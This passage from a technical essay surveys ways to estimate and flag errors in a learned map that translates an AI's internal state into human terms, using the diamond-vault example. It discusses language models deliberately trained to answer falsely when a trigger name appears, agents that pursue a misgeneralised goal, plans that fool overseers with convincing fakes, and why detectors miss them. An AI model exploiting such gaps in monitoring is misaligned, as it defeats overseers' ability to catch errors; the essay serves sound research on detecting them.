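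In the image experiment, the main classifier learned to recognise ten kinds of animal and vehicle, and the test then showed it photographs of house numbers. DEUP's predicted errors had a rank correlation of 0.426 with the actual errors, where 1 means the predictions put the errors in perfect order and 0 means they are no help. This was the best result of the five methods, but DEUP still often put errors in the wrong order. An ensemble of separately trained networks scored 0.381, and the weakest method scored 0.287. The test also had a clear right answer for each house number, "none of the ten categories", and Plan C has no equivalent.

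*When Alpha Breaks* (2026) adapts DEUP to a model that ranks stocks. It reports that the estimated error tended to be highest where the model's signal was strongest, with a median rank correlation of 0.616, and that betting less on the uncertain stocks therefore failed. A penalty based on estimated error could likewise fall most heavily on an agent's best plans.

For language models, the second model is usually a probe, a small model that reads the larger model's internal activations and predicts whether its answer is right. *DUD* (2026) compares several probes on four question-answering datasets. Its own probe had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.88, while three older probes had between 0.60 and 0.79. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. A probe that performs well on average can still misjudge particular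 kinds of error. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), a probe gave well-calibrated probabilities on problems it hadn't seen, yet it rated one type of wrong solution above near misses.

These probes read the model's internals, and the vault's second model probably should too. If it reads only the translation F(s_M), plan C looks like a very secure diamond and will get a low estimate. There is some indirect evidence for preferring internals in Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*. They wanted to predict how training a language model on one value, such as honesty, would change its behaviour on others. They took four base models and two training methods, trained a separate copy on each of 49 values, and scored every copy on 66 values in scenarios where two values conflict. If a model's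 score on a value was a before training and a′ afterwards, they measured the change as

(a′ − a)/(1 − a) if the score rose, and (a′ − a)/a if it fell

This gave a table of 49 by 66 effects for each combination of model and method. They then checked whether training on one value had more effect on values with similar representations. Similarity between the values' written descriptions barely predicted the effects (ρ = 0.05). Similarity between the model's activations when it applied the values predicted them much better (ρ = 0.45), although a symmetric measure could have reached at most 0.89. Some of the improvement came from using examples of behaviour, since comparing the text of example responses also worked better than comparing descriptions.

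The activation measure also predicted robustness. Liu and colleagues trained 64 models on six values each, then inserted a message opposing those values into the conversation. Models whose six values had similar activations were more likely to stick to them afterwards (ρ = 0.43). These results concern averages over many scenarios, so they don't provide an error estimate for a single state. But they suggest that we shouldn't rely on human descriptions alone to estimate how a machine will generalise.

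The second model can't learn to predict a translation mistake if the label contains the same mistake. If the held-out scenes include a fake that fooled the people labelling them, a human simulator's answer will match the label and the recorded error will be 0. The second model will then learn that similar scenes are safe.

### Disagreement among several maps

The most common estimator needs no labels beyond those used to train F. The designers train several maps on the same data from different random starting points and measure how much their answers differ at the new state. If map i values a plan at u_i, the mean of the M values is ū and the estimate is twice the sample standard deviation, then

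ê = 2√( Σ(u_i − ū)² / (M − 1) )

The factor of two is a choice. *RubricWorld* (2026) uses the same standard deviation across five models to help choose edits to a language model's grading instructions, and cautions that this number measures disagreement between the models and isn't a calibrated confidence interval.

Here are the results for five maps in the vault. The last row instead uses five maps that all learned the same mistake.

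| Plan | Values from the five maps | Mean | Estimated error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 7.1, 7.4, 7.5, 7.6, 7.9 | 7.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| C | 4.8, 8.0, 9.5, 11.0, 14.2 | 9.5 | 7.0 | 6.5 |
| C, shared mistake | 9.4, 9.5, 9.5, 9.5, 9.6 | 9.5 | 0.1 | 6.5 |

For plan B, the squared differences from the mean add up to 0.34. Dividing by 4 gives 0.085, taking the square root gives 0.29, and doubling that gives about 0.6. For plan C, the squared differences add up to 48.68, and the same steps give about 7.0. With the shared mistake, they add up to only 0.02, so the estimated error is about 0.1. That is lower than the estimate for plan A, in which the diamond never leaves its pedestal.

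The reason is easy to see if we split each map's error into a part c that all the maps share and a part d_i of its own:

u_i = U* + c + d_i

Adding the same c to every value changes the mean but not the standard deviation, which depends only on the d_i. The maps share a small error even in the first two rows, where they all overestimate the true utility.

If two maps differ by r, at least one of them must be off by at least r/2. The highest and lowest values for plan C differ by 9.4, so at least one of those maps is off by 4.7 or more. A cautious agent needs an upper limit on the error, but agreement between maps does not provide one.

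Lahlou and colleagues make this criticism of ensembles in general, and *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) repeats it for networks that replace engineering simulations. Shared mistakes seem especially likely in the vault. All five maps are trained on the same labelled scenes, including any that people mislabelled, so they could all become human simulators and make the same mistake on every convincing fake.

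Language models give some idea of how common shared mistakes are, even when different companies train the models:

- In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although there was no publicly stated link between them. More accurate models tended to share more errors.
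- In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three leading models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.
- *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) finds an average correlation of 0.83 between models' errors on rough numerical estimates, or about 0.65 after reducing the influence of extreme cases. Mistakes in the answer key explained little of it.

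Disagreement is still informative for some questions. *Wrong Together* (2026) uses language models to simulate people's answers and checks whether disagreement between the models reveals bad estimates. Disagreement was a better guide to errors in the difference between two estimates (an AUROC of 0.87) than to errors in the estimates themselves (0.16 lower). An error that affects both estimates equally cancels when they are subtracted. An agent choosing between plans also has to compare them, so the maps' disagreement over how much better plan C is than plan B might be more useful than their disagreement over plan C alone. This wouldn't help with a mistake that affects only plan C.

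Tests on world models, which are learned models that predict how an environment will change, are closer to the vault example. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) examines an ensemble that predicts a robot's movements. Disagreement among its members was good at identifying which predictions had larger errors, but it gave the wrong size for those errors at every number of steps ahead, and was already too small after one step. Rescaling the disagreement corrected intervals of one standard deviation but not of two, and the evidence was mixed on recordings that the model hadn't learned from. Each member also has to predict from its own previous prediction, because when every member receives the ensemble's average at each step, their disagreement doesn't track the accumulated error.

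Disagreement between models can also fail to rank states by their error. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) tests five copies of a world model that differ only in their random seeds. With actions like those in the training data, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.678. With random actions it was 0.027, too low to show any relationship. Disagreement became less informative as either the starting situation or the actions moved away from the training data, which is where the agent would need it most. The predicted futures also drifted towards familiar states when the real ones didn't. This suggests that an agent that judges plans by their predicted outcomes may underestimate how unfamiliar the real outcomes will be.

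### A critic that tries to disagree

The members of an ordinary ensemble disagree only by chance. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, instead train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the first on labelled source examples and disagree with it as much as possible on unlabelled target examples. If the critic can do both, the labelled data do not rule out large errors by the first classifier on the target examples.

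They define the disagreement discrepancy between classifiers h and h′ as

Δ(h, h′) = ε_T(h, h′) − ε_S(h, h′)

where ε_T(h, h′) is the share of target cases on which they disagree and ε_S(h, h′) is the corresponding share of source cases. If y* gives the true labels, then ε_T(h) = ε_S(h) + Δ(h, y*) by definition. Nobody can compute Δ(h, y*) without target labels, so Rosenfeld and Garg assume that it is no larger than Δ(h, h′) for the critic h′. With probability at least 1 − δ, this gives

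ε_T(h) ≤ ε̂_S(h) + Δ̂(h, h′) + √( (n_S + 4n_T) log(1/δ) / (2n_S n_T) )

Hats mark estimates from samples, and n_S and n_T are the numbers of source and target examples. Suppose a classifier misclassifies 2% of familiar vault scenes, and a critic disagrees with it on 3% of familiar scenes and 40% of new ones. With 10,000 examples of each and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.02 + 0.37 + 0.03, or about 42%.

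Across 11 image datasets, the bound held in 99% to 100% of cases, depending on which of the classifier's internal values the critic took as input. These figures exclude training methods that deliberately make source and target examples look alike inside the model. Four earlier methods, which aimed at accurate predictions instead of safe ones, avoided underestimating the error in only 12% to 30% of the same cases. However, the bound was looser, with an average gap between predicted and actual error of 0.15 to 0.28, compared with 0.07 to 0.11 for the earlier methods.

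The bound can fail with the excluded training methods because source and target examples look alike inside the model, so a critic can't treat them differently. One version of the bound held only 75% of the time with these methods. The same would presumably happen if a real diamond and a perfect fake had identical features in the critic's input. The critic could then disagree with the human simulator about the fakes only by also disagreeing about the real diamonds, so the estimated error would stay low.

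*On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) points out that the bound also depends on how well training finds the largest possible disagreement, because a weak critic makes the first classifier look too good. *ODD* (2025) generalises the bound to cases where the correct labelling rule may change between source and target, but this brings back a term that, like κ, requires target labels.

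Rosenfeld and Garg state that error under a change of distribution cannot be bounded without assumptions. Their assumption is easier to judge than most, but it describes an average over many target cases. With a single target state and 10,000 source examples, the square-root term alone is about 1.5, so the bound is uninformative for a single plan.

### Acting on one dissenting map

In an online discussion of the vault problem, a reader suggested training many diverse maps and investigating whenever even one of them indicates that the diamond is gone. In the first version of plan C, one of the five maps gives the plan a value of 4.8, lower than any map's value for plan B. Averaging hides this low value, but under the reader's rule it would prompt an investigation.

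*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) illustrates how often a majority vote can miss an answer that some models get right. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

The Alignment Research Center's reply broadly agreed with the suggestion but added that the rule works only if nobody has optimised the maps to give alarming outputs or to differ for its own sake. A map that fits every training scene and outputs "gone" everywhere else is easy to build. Any training method that rewards novelty may produce such a map, which would raise an alarm about every new plan. Rosenfeld and Garg's critic is close to being such a map. Its objections show that another answer is consistent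 with the data, which is much weaker than evidence that the diamond is missing.

Without that pressure, the rule depends on chance. If each map had an independent 10% chance of becoming a direct translator, five maps would include at least one 41% of the time, and fifty maps 99.5% of the time. But maps that learn from the same data aren't independent, so adding more may not help. False alarms also accumulate. If each of fifty independent maps wrongly flagged 2% of ordinary states, about 64% of ordinary states would trigger at least one false alarm.

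### Conformal intervals

Conformal prediction turns a list of past errors into an interval with a guaranteed chance of containing the truth. It works for any map F, however inaccurate. The designers take n labelled states that F hasn't learned from, called the calibration set, and sort F's errors on them from smallest to largest. To keep the chance that the interval misses the truth to at most α, they use the error in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as its half-width, following *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021). With 99 calibration states and α = 0.1, this is the 90th smallest error. If that error is 0.4, the true utility of a new state will be within 0.4 of its translated utility at least 90% of the time.

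The guarantee requires the new state to come from the same distribution as the calibration set. It also holds only on average over states, so F could be accurate on every ordinary state and badly wrong on all of the strangest 10%, and the 90% guarantee would still hold. This simple version gives every plan the same interval, so plans A and C look equally safe.

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) extends the method to a new distribution of inputs. It weights each state by the density ratio

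w(s_M) = (probability of s_M in the new distribution) / (probability of s_M in the old one)

Calibration errors from states that are more common in the new distribution then count more. The method also gives the new state a weight and treats its error as infinitely large. Suppose that all 99 calibration states have a weight of 1 and α is still 0.1. If the new state's weight is 1, the interval uses the 90th smallest error, as before. If its weight is 10, the interval uses the largest of the 99 errors. If its weight is 21, it accounts for more than a tenth of the total weight, so the interval becomes infinitely wide.

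An infinitely wide interval would be a good warning about plan C, but the designers would have to know the ratio to compute it. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) derives the guarantee for a known ratio. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) notes that one can learn the ratio from data, and that weighting makes the results less reliable because it reduces the effective number of calibration states. A common estimate of that number is (Σw)²/Σw². If 90 of the 99 states have a weight of 0.1 and the other nine have a weight of 10, this estimate is about 11. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which the ratio reaches about 21 for one group of inputs. Any bound that scales with the largest ratio then treats the calibration set as 21 times smaller than it is.

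Learning the ratio requires a sample from the new distribution, and a single candidate plan doesn't provide one. The theorem also assumes overlap, meaning that the new distribution contains no states that were impossible in the old one (*KMM-CP*, 2026). If nothing like plan C could have appeared in the calibration set, the ratio has no finite value and the guarantee doesn't apply.

The other condition is that the relationship between inputs and correct outputs stays the same. A convincing fake breaks this condition if the input is camera footage, because the same footage used to show a real diamond. The condition can still hold if the input is a machine state that records the fake, since the true utility of a given machine state doesn't change. This is another reason to estimate errors from the machine state, although the labels still have to be correct.

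### Comparing the machine's and the person's predictions

Viteri's training loss could also serve as a fifth estimator. He trains F to reduce the mismatch between his two routes to the next human state, but one could compute the same mismatch at a new state and treat a large value as a warning. This is an inference from his proposal, and he doesn't test it.

The input would be one machine state, its observations and the two prediction functions. The output could be the gap between the utilities of the two resulting human states:

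ê(s_M) = |U_H(s_H1) − U_H(s_H2)|

This requires no true utilities and no sample of similar states, so it is attractive for judging a single plan. But like disagreement between maps, it gives only a lower limit on the error, because the two routes can agree when both are wrong, as they did for swapped labels, human simulators and plan C.

The mismatch can also be large when F is right. Suppose the machine predicts a ceiling collapse that no person would expect. F correctly translates the present as "diamond safe" and the next moment as "diamond crushed", but the human model predicts that the diamond will still be safe. The person's lack of foresight then looks like a translation error. An agent that avoided every such mismatch would tend to avoid plans that depend on information the machine has and the owner lacks, even when F could translate their outcomes correctly.

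It might work better as an extra input to the second model in Lahlou and colleagues' method. Labelled scenes would show how often a mismatch of a given size means F is wrong and how often it means the person was merely surprised. A human simulator would still go undetected, because it produces no mismatch for the second model to learn from.

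## Deciding when to flag a state

The designers pick a threshold τ and flag every state where the estimated error ê exceeds it. The estimates for plans A, B and C are 0.2, 0.6 and 7.0, so a threshold of 1 flags only plan C. A threshold of 0.5 also flags plan B, which is the best of the three for the owner.

No threshold can correct for estimates that are in the wrong order. When five maps all made the same mistake about plan C, its estimated error was only 0.1, and any threshold low enough to flag plan C would also flag plan A.

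### Choosing the threshold

The designers can test thresholds on labelled states held back from training. They first set the largest acceptable error, for example one unit of utility. For each threshold, they then count the misses (unflagged states with an error above that limit) and the false alarms (flagged states with an error below it). A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but more misses.

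The best balance depends on what each mistake costs, as Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, point out. Suppose that someone reviews every flagged state and always reaches the right verdict. If a state has a probability p of being untranslatable, flagging it is worthwhile when

p × (cost of a miss) > (cost of a review)

In the vault, a miss lowers true utility by 4.0, the difference between plans B and C. If a review lowers it by 0.05, any state with more than a 1.25% chance of being untranslatable is worth flagging.

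The false-alarm rate is easy to measure because ordinary states are plentiful, but the miss rate is much harder. If one state in 1,000 is untranslatable, the designers would need to label about 100,000 states to collect 100 untranslatable ones. Even then, their estimate of the share that the detector catches would be accurate only to within about four percentage points, and the collection would probably still contain nothing like plan C.

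One way to avoid this is to set the threshold using only familiar states. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) describes an agent that asks for help when its confidence in its next action falls below a chosen percentile, such as the 20th, of its confidence during training. The vault's designers could similarly set τ at the 95th percentile of ê on ordinary held-out states, which would flag about 5% of those states.

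However, the 5% applies only to states like the held-out ones. Mallen and colleagues note a related difficulty, that a detector trained on easy questions should also treat hard questions as normal when the model answers them truthfully. Similarly, Plan B's translation is good enough to act on, but a threshold based on quieter scenes might flag most plans like it.

### Why most flags may be false

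Suppose that one state in 1,000 is untranslatable, and that a detector flags 95% of the untranslatable states and 5% of the others. These would be the results for 100,000 states:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untranslatable | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Translatable | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,090 | 94,910 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 flags are right, or about 1.9%. In general, if π is the share of states that are untranslatable, r is the share of those that the detector catches and f is the false-alarm rate, then

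share of flags that are right = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

For half the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%.

A detector like this could still be worth having. With the costs above, reviewing 5,090 flags costs about 255 and the five misses cost 20, for a total of about 275, compared with 400 for the 100 misses without the detector. But if each review cost 0.1 instead of 0.05, the total would be about 529, and the owner would be better off without the detector. The calculation also assumes that a reviewer will still notice a real problem after clearing fifty harmless states.

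The base rate depends on where the states come from. An agent that searches for high translated utility will probably find untranslatable states more often than chance. If one in ten of its chosen plans led to such a state, about 68% of the same detector's flags would be correct. However, the detector might catch fewer than 95% of these states, because the search could lead disproportionately to ones the detector misses.

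### Detectors that measure unfamiliarity

Many detectors don't estimate an error at all. They measure how far a new input is from the training data, often using the model's internal activations. Let z be the list of activations at the new state, and let μ and Σ be the mean and covariance of the activations on trusted training states. The Mahalanobis distance is

d_M(z) = √( (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) )

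The inverse covariance Σ⁻¹ adjusts for how much each activation normally varies and which ones vary together. Suppose one activation has a standard deviation of 10 and another, unrelated to it, has one of 0.1. A change of 5 in the first counts as half a standard deviation, while a change of 1 in the second counts as ten.

Nearest-neighbour distance instead compares the new state with individual training states:

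d_k(z) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

Here z₍ₖ₎ is the k-th closest training state, and the bars mean Euclidean distance. The two measures can disagree. If half the training states are close to −5 on some activation and the other half close to 5, a new state at 0 is at the mean, so its Mahalanobis distance is 0. But its nearest neighbour is about 5 away, which correctly indicates that nothing like it appeared in training.

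Another approach is to train a generative model, which learns how probable different inputs are, and flag the improbable ones. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) showed that this can fail seriously. Several kinds of generative model trained on photographs of animals and vehicles assigned higher probabilities to photographs of house numbers than to photographs of animals and vehicles. A detector that flagged low probabilities would therefore have treated the house numbers as especially normal.

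Their explanation was that the house-number images have similar average pixel values but vary less, so they lie close to the centre of the learned distribution. Reducing an image's contrast alone could raise its likelihood under the model.

Mahalanobis distance can also make an unusual state look typical. Suppose a machine state has 1,000 independent activations, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Nearly all training states will have a squared distance from the mean of roughly 1,000. A state in which every activation is exactly average has a distance of 0, so it looks like the most typical state possible, even though it would almost never occur. Flagging unusually small distances as well as large ones would catch this state, but other strange states could still have an ordinary distance.

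In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) ask whether any method could avoid such failures. They consider algorithms that train only on familiar inputs. They call detection learnable only if an algorithm's error approaches the lowest possible error as the training data grow, for every allowed distribution of unfamiliar inputs. They prove that no algorithm can achieve this in several broad settings.

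One obstacle is overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. If the same footage can show a real diamond or a fake, the best decision depends on how common fakes are, which can't be estimated from training data without fakes. Reading the machine state instead of the footage might remove the overlap. But Fang and colleagues show that even without overlap, learning to detect unfamiliar inputs can be impossible when the range of inputs is infinite and the detector's flexibility is limited. It is possible in some narrower settings, such as a finite set of inputs with no overlap and a class of detectors that can divide those inputs in almost any way.

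These results rule out a guarantee that covers every kind of unfamiliar state, but a detector may still work well on particular kinds, as long as its designers have good reasons to expect them.

### A new shelf, a faulty sensor and a mirror image

Unfamiliarity and error come apart on the kinds of state described at the outset. The table compares a distance-based flag with a flag based on a good estimate of the error:

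| State | Is the translation right? | Distance-based flag | Error-based flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond on a new shelf | Yes | False alarm | No flag |
| Familiar sensor fault that F ignores | No | Miss | Correct flag |
| State with no human counterpart | No correct translation | Correct flag if the activations are unusual | Correct flag |

The last column is optimistic. If the people who labelled the scenes didn't know about the sensor fault, an error estimator trained on their labels would miss it too. The last row also depends on which states are unusual for the machine. A state that people have no concept for might be ordinary for the machine, with activations close to those of many training states.

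An online discussion of automated ontology identification (getting a machine to learn human concepts from a limited set of easy cases) illustrates how the right answer depends on values. Suppose a plan turns the diamond into its own mirror image. No training scene included anything like this, but the owner has no reason to care. Then suppose a surgical robot does the same to a patient. F might translate the result as "healthy", since all the organs are present and working, but the patient could not eat any food that currently exists on Earth and would starve.

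Measuring only how far the atoms have moved from their usual arrangement gives a detector no basis for distinguishing these cases, but the error in utility is zero for the diamond and very large for the patient. A participant in the discussion says that what matters is whether a state is out-of-distribution with respect to our values.

The designers could flag both cases and accept the false alarm about the diamond. The participant considers this reasonable but doubts that a learned model would learn the rule on its own. Banning all very sophisticated plans would be simpler, but it would make the system less useful than less cautious competitors.

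An error estimator can distinguish the diamond from the patient only if its training includes evidence that left and right matter for bodies. If five maps all lacked this distinction, they would all classify the patient as healthy. It is therefore right to use error instead of distance, but doing so doesn't provide the missing information about what people need.

The same discussion gives an example in which every paragliding pilot in the training data is either licensed and experienced or neither. Ideally, a detector would flag a pilot who is licensed but inexperienced, since that combination is new. But if the unlicensed pilots also happened to be called John, Sarah and Kelly, an unlicensed beginner called Maria would be a new combination too, and the data alone don't show which combinations matter. Every detector has to treat some features as more important than others, and that choice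 determines what it flags.

### Tests on deliberately unreliable models

No one has directly tested flags for a machine-to-human translation map. The nearest evidence comes from language models that researchers deliberately made unreliable.

Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it contained the name Bob. For example, under one faulty rule, a city is in the northern hemisphere if its longitude is greater than 0.

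They then built a detector using only Alice's easy questions. At each layer of the model, a probe predicted the answer from the activations. For each new question, the researchers combined the probes' outputs into one list and measured its Mahalanobis distance from the lists for Alice's easy questions. They tested whether this distance could distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions. The average AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.95, depending on the type of probe.

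The 2023 result was encouraging, but every normal prompt in the test contained the same name, so a detector could do well just by detecting that the name was missing. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, removed this shortcut by using 16 names for the reliable role and 16 for the unreliable one, and by testing the detectors on names absent from their training data. On Mistral 7B, one of their two language models, the extra names made detection harder or no easier on all but one dataset.

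Mahalanobis distance on activations now had an average AUROC of 0.816 on Mistral 7B and 0.741 on Llama 3.1 8B. To see what this would mean for flags, we can assume that the detector's scores follow normal distributions with equal spread for reliable and unreliable answers. The table sets the false-alarm rate at 5% and reuses the base rate of one in 1,000:

| Detector | AUROC | Share caught | Share of flags that are right |
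|---|---|---|---|
| The detector in the base-rate example | 0.99 | 95% | 1.9% |
| Mallen and colleagues, best probes | 0.95 | 75% | 1.5% |
| Johnston and colleagues, Mistral | 0.82 | 36% | 0.7% |
| Johnston and colleagues, Llama | 0.74 | 23% | 0.5% |

The conversion is rough, but it shows that the base-rate example assumed a much better detector than these.

Results also varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On arithmetic, the best detectors were almost perfect for both models. On whether a city has more than 30,000 people, the average AUROC was 0.909 for Mistral but 0.494 for Llama, which is no better than guessing, even though Llama had learned the faulty rule. This dataset is an extreme case, since the correct answer was "yes" for all the easy examples and "no" for all the hard ones, but a detector for unfamiliar states would have to cope with such cases.

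Johnston and colleagues also looked separately at the questions where the faulty rule gave the correct answer. Mahalanobis distance did slightly better on these (0.828 for Mistral) than on the questions where the rule's answer was wrong (0.790). This suggests the detector responded to a change in how the model worked, whether or not the answer was wrong. If the aim is to flag errors, many of its successes on the first group would count as false alarms.

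Using several detectors may not help much. Across datasets and layers, the performance of Mahalanobis distance and local outlier factor, which compares how crowded the area around a state is with the areas around its neighbours, had a correlation of 0.97. Both methods therefore tended to fail on the same datasets and layers. Detectors that used estimates of how each part of the network affected the answer were less similar (a correlation of 0.60), but simply combining them with activation-based detectors didn't improve the results.

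Access to unlabelled examples from the test did help, and one method that used them reached an average of 0.936 on Mistral. But the designers would need to have already collected the unusual states, so this approach is more useful for preventing a repeated failure than for catching its first occurrence.

### A coin in the wrong place

A vault-minding agent might also face an unfamiliar situation that looks almost identical to familiar ones. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a simple example from CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent often ran past it to the end. It had learned a goal that matched the intended one only in training, a failure known as goal misgeneralisation.

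Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* reports an attempt to detect this, based on a paper by Czempin and colleagues (2026) that he lists as still under submission. At each step, the agent could continue or ask for help. If it asked, an expert took over for the rest of the level. The researchers varied how readily each detector triggered a request for help, then compared the average score at each rate of requests. The baseline requested help at random at the start of a level, regardless of the situation.

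Two of the more sophisticated detectors failed to beat random asking. One was an ensemble. The other, called SVDD, learns a compact region around the training data and flags whatever falls outside it. The best results came from two simple methods:

- MaxProb asked for help when the agent's highest action probability fell below a threshold.
- The heuristic asked with a fixed probability at every step, without looking at the game at all.

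The heuristic works because a successful agent finishes quickly. With a 1% chance of asking at each step, an agent that gets the coin in 50 steps has a 39% chance of asking first, while one still going after 500 steps has almost certainly asked. Plaut points out that the heuristic depends on the wrong goal being harmless, since running to the wall only wastes time. It would be useless in the vault if the agent carried out plan C before asking.

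Plaut suggests that the sophisticated detectors failed because the change, the movement of one small yellow object, was subtler than those studied in most detection research. Training may have added to the difficulty because the agent never needed to track the coin separately from the end of the level, so its activations might barely change when the coin moves. A vault agent's activations would be similarly uninformative about any distinction it had never needed to represent.

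The experiment doesn't show that uncertainty is useless in CoinRun. *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019) tested agents on new levels of the game, where the danger was dying and the layout was unfamiliar. Agents asked for help according to

U = αμ + βσ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of five agents' estimates of how well things will go, and α and β are weights. After training on 10 levels, including σ improved predictions of a disaster one step ahead. The researchers thought that dangers which develop over many steps were the hard part. In this test, the unfamiliar layout also caused the failures, so disagreement about the layout was relevant. The moved coin changes what the agent ought to do without making the level any harder to cross.

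The timing of a flag also matters. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* reports an earlier version of Plaut's experiment, in which asking for help based on action probabilities always beat not asking. However, the agent often began asking repeatedly only after it had made a mistake. A vault's owner would need the flag before the plan was carried out.

### Flagging unusual reasons

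A detector could instead look at why the machine predicts a good outcome. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed this in 2022, and ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* illustrates it with the vault:

1. Collect cases where the diamond appears to stay in the vault and really does.
2. Find an explanation, in terms of the predictor's internal computation, of why it predicts that appearance.
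3. When the predictor forecasts the same appearance in a new case, check whether the explanation still accounts for it.
4. Flag the case if it doesn't.

The normal explanation might be that the cameras receive light from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same only because the thief copied the diamond's appearance. Even an atom-for-atom copy would fail the test, because the real diamond's atoms stay in place because small disturbances can't dislodge them, and a swap isn't a small disturbance.

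Unlike the distance-based detectors, the method flags unusual processing rather than unusual inputs. ARC notes that a model can process an ordinary input abnormally or a strange input normally. A diamond on a new shelf would therefore pass if the predictor reached its forecast in the usual way. If a sensor fault had produced false pictures in the supposedly trusted cases, however, the method would treat those pictures as part of the normal explanation.

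The method could also flag harmless plans. If a jeweller took the diamond out for cleaning and put it back between two camera frames, the normal explanation would fail just as it does for a theft. ARC argues that a diamond that appears safe for the normal reason probably is safe, but a diamond could also be safe for an unusual reason, so someone would still have to review the flags.

Neyman (2023), in *Heuristic Arguments*, a talk about ARC's work, explains why ordinary outlier detection on activations isn't enough. It may treat all directions in the activations as equally important, although some affect behaviour much more than others. It may also miss anomalies that aren't a linear function of the activations. Neyman gives the product of three activations as an example of a feature that ARC might need.

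The product of several activations could reveal an unfamiliar state that Mahalanobis distance misses. Suppose that three activations each equal 1 or −1, that their product is always 1 in training, and that the four possible combinations are equally common. Each activation then has a mean of 0, and no two are correlated, so every training state has a Mahalanobis distance of √3. A new state where all three equal −1 has the same distance, even though its product is −1, which never happened in training. Nearest-neighbour distance would reveal the difference in this example, but with thousands of activations, normal variation in the others could easily hide it.

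Neyman describes using the features from the explanation to predict how much reward the model will get on a new input. If the model gets a high reward and the features predicted it, the model is probably doing well for the same reason as before. The system raises a flag when the features didn't predict the high reward.

Finding the explanations is the difficult part. In 2022, ARC had no adequate definition of "explanation" and was devoting about a third of its research to developing one. According to *Heuristic explanations*, a summary of the programme, the current aim is to make predictions about a network's outputs that are provably at least as accurate as estimates from sampling those outputs. One intended use is detecting anomalies.

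According to *Returning to ARC*, written in 2026 by ARC's returning executive director, people can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves random mathematics problems of a simple kind, but nobody can work out that rate by analysing how the network operates. The plan depends on good explanations existing for all computational behaviour and on finding them being tractable for neural networks. The director thinks the first is very likely but gives the second less than even odds.

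The director gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, ARC has a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

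## Turning the estimate into a utility penalty

When a detector flags a plan, somebody still has to decide what to do about it. A penalty works earlier, by changing which plan the agent prefers. The designers replace translated utility with a penalised utility:

U_H(F(s_M)) − λê(s_M)

Here λ is the penalty weight. Reinforcement learning has a standard formula of the same form. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, gives it as r − λu, where r is the reward and u measures the uncertainty of a learned model.

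### A guarantee when λ is 1

The case for the penalty is clearest when λ is 1 and the estimate never falls short of the actual error, so that ê(s_M) ≥ e(s_M) at every state. Translated utility is then within ê(s_M) of true utility, either above or below it. Subtracting ê(s_M) gives

U*(s_M) − 2ê(s_M) ≤ U_H(F(s_M)) − ê(s_M) ≤ U*(s_M)

So penalised utility never exceeds true utility, and it falls short by at most twice the estimated error.

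Most plans pass through many states. Let γ be a discount factor just below 1, so that utility t steps from now counts γᵗ times as much as utility now. For a policy π, let J*(π) be the expected discounted sum of true utility, J_pen(π) the same sum for penalised utility, and E(π) the same sum for estimated error. Let π̂ be the policy with the highest penalised return and π* the policy with the highest true return. Then:

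- J*(π̂) ≥ J_pen(π̂), because penalised utility never exceeds true utility.
- J_pen(π̂) ≥ J_pen(π*), because the agent chose π̂ for its penalised return.
- J_pen(π*) ≥ J*(π*) − 2E(π*), because the penalty lowers each state's utility by at most 2ê below its true value.

Together these give

J*(π̂) ≥ J*(π*) − 2E(π*)

*MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) proves a result of this form for errors in predicting what will happen next. Applying it to translated utility is an inference, but the algebra is the same.

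The loss depends only on the estimated error along the best policy's path. F can be badly wrong almost everywhere else, as long as ê is high there. In the vault example, plan B is truly the best of the three and has an estimated error of 0.6, so the owner is guaranteed at least 7.0 − 1.2 = 5.8.

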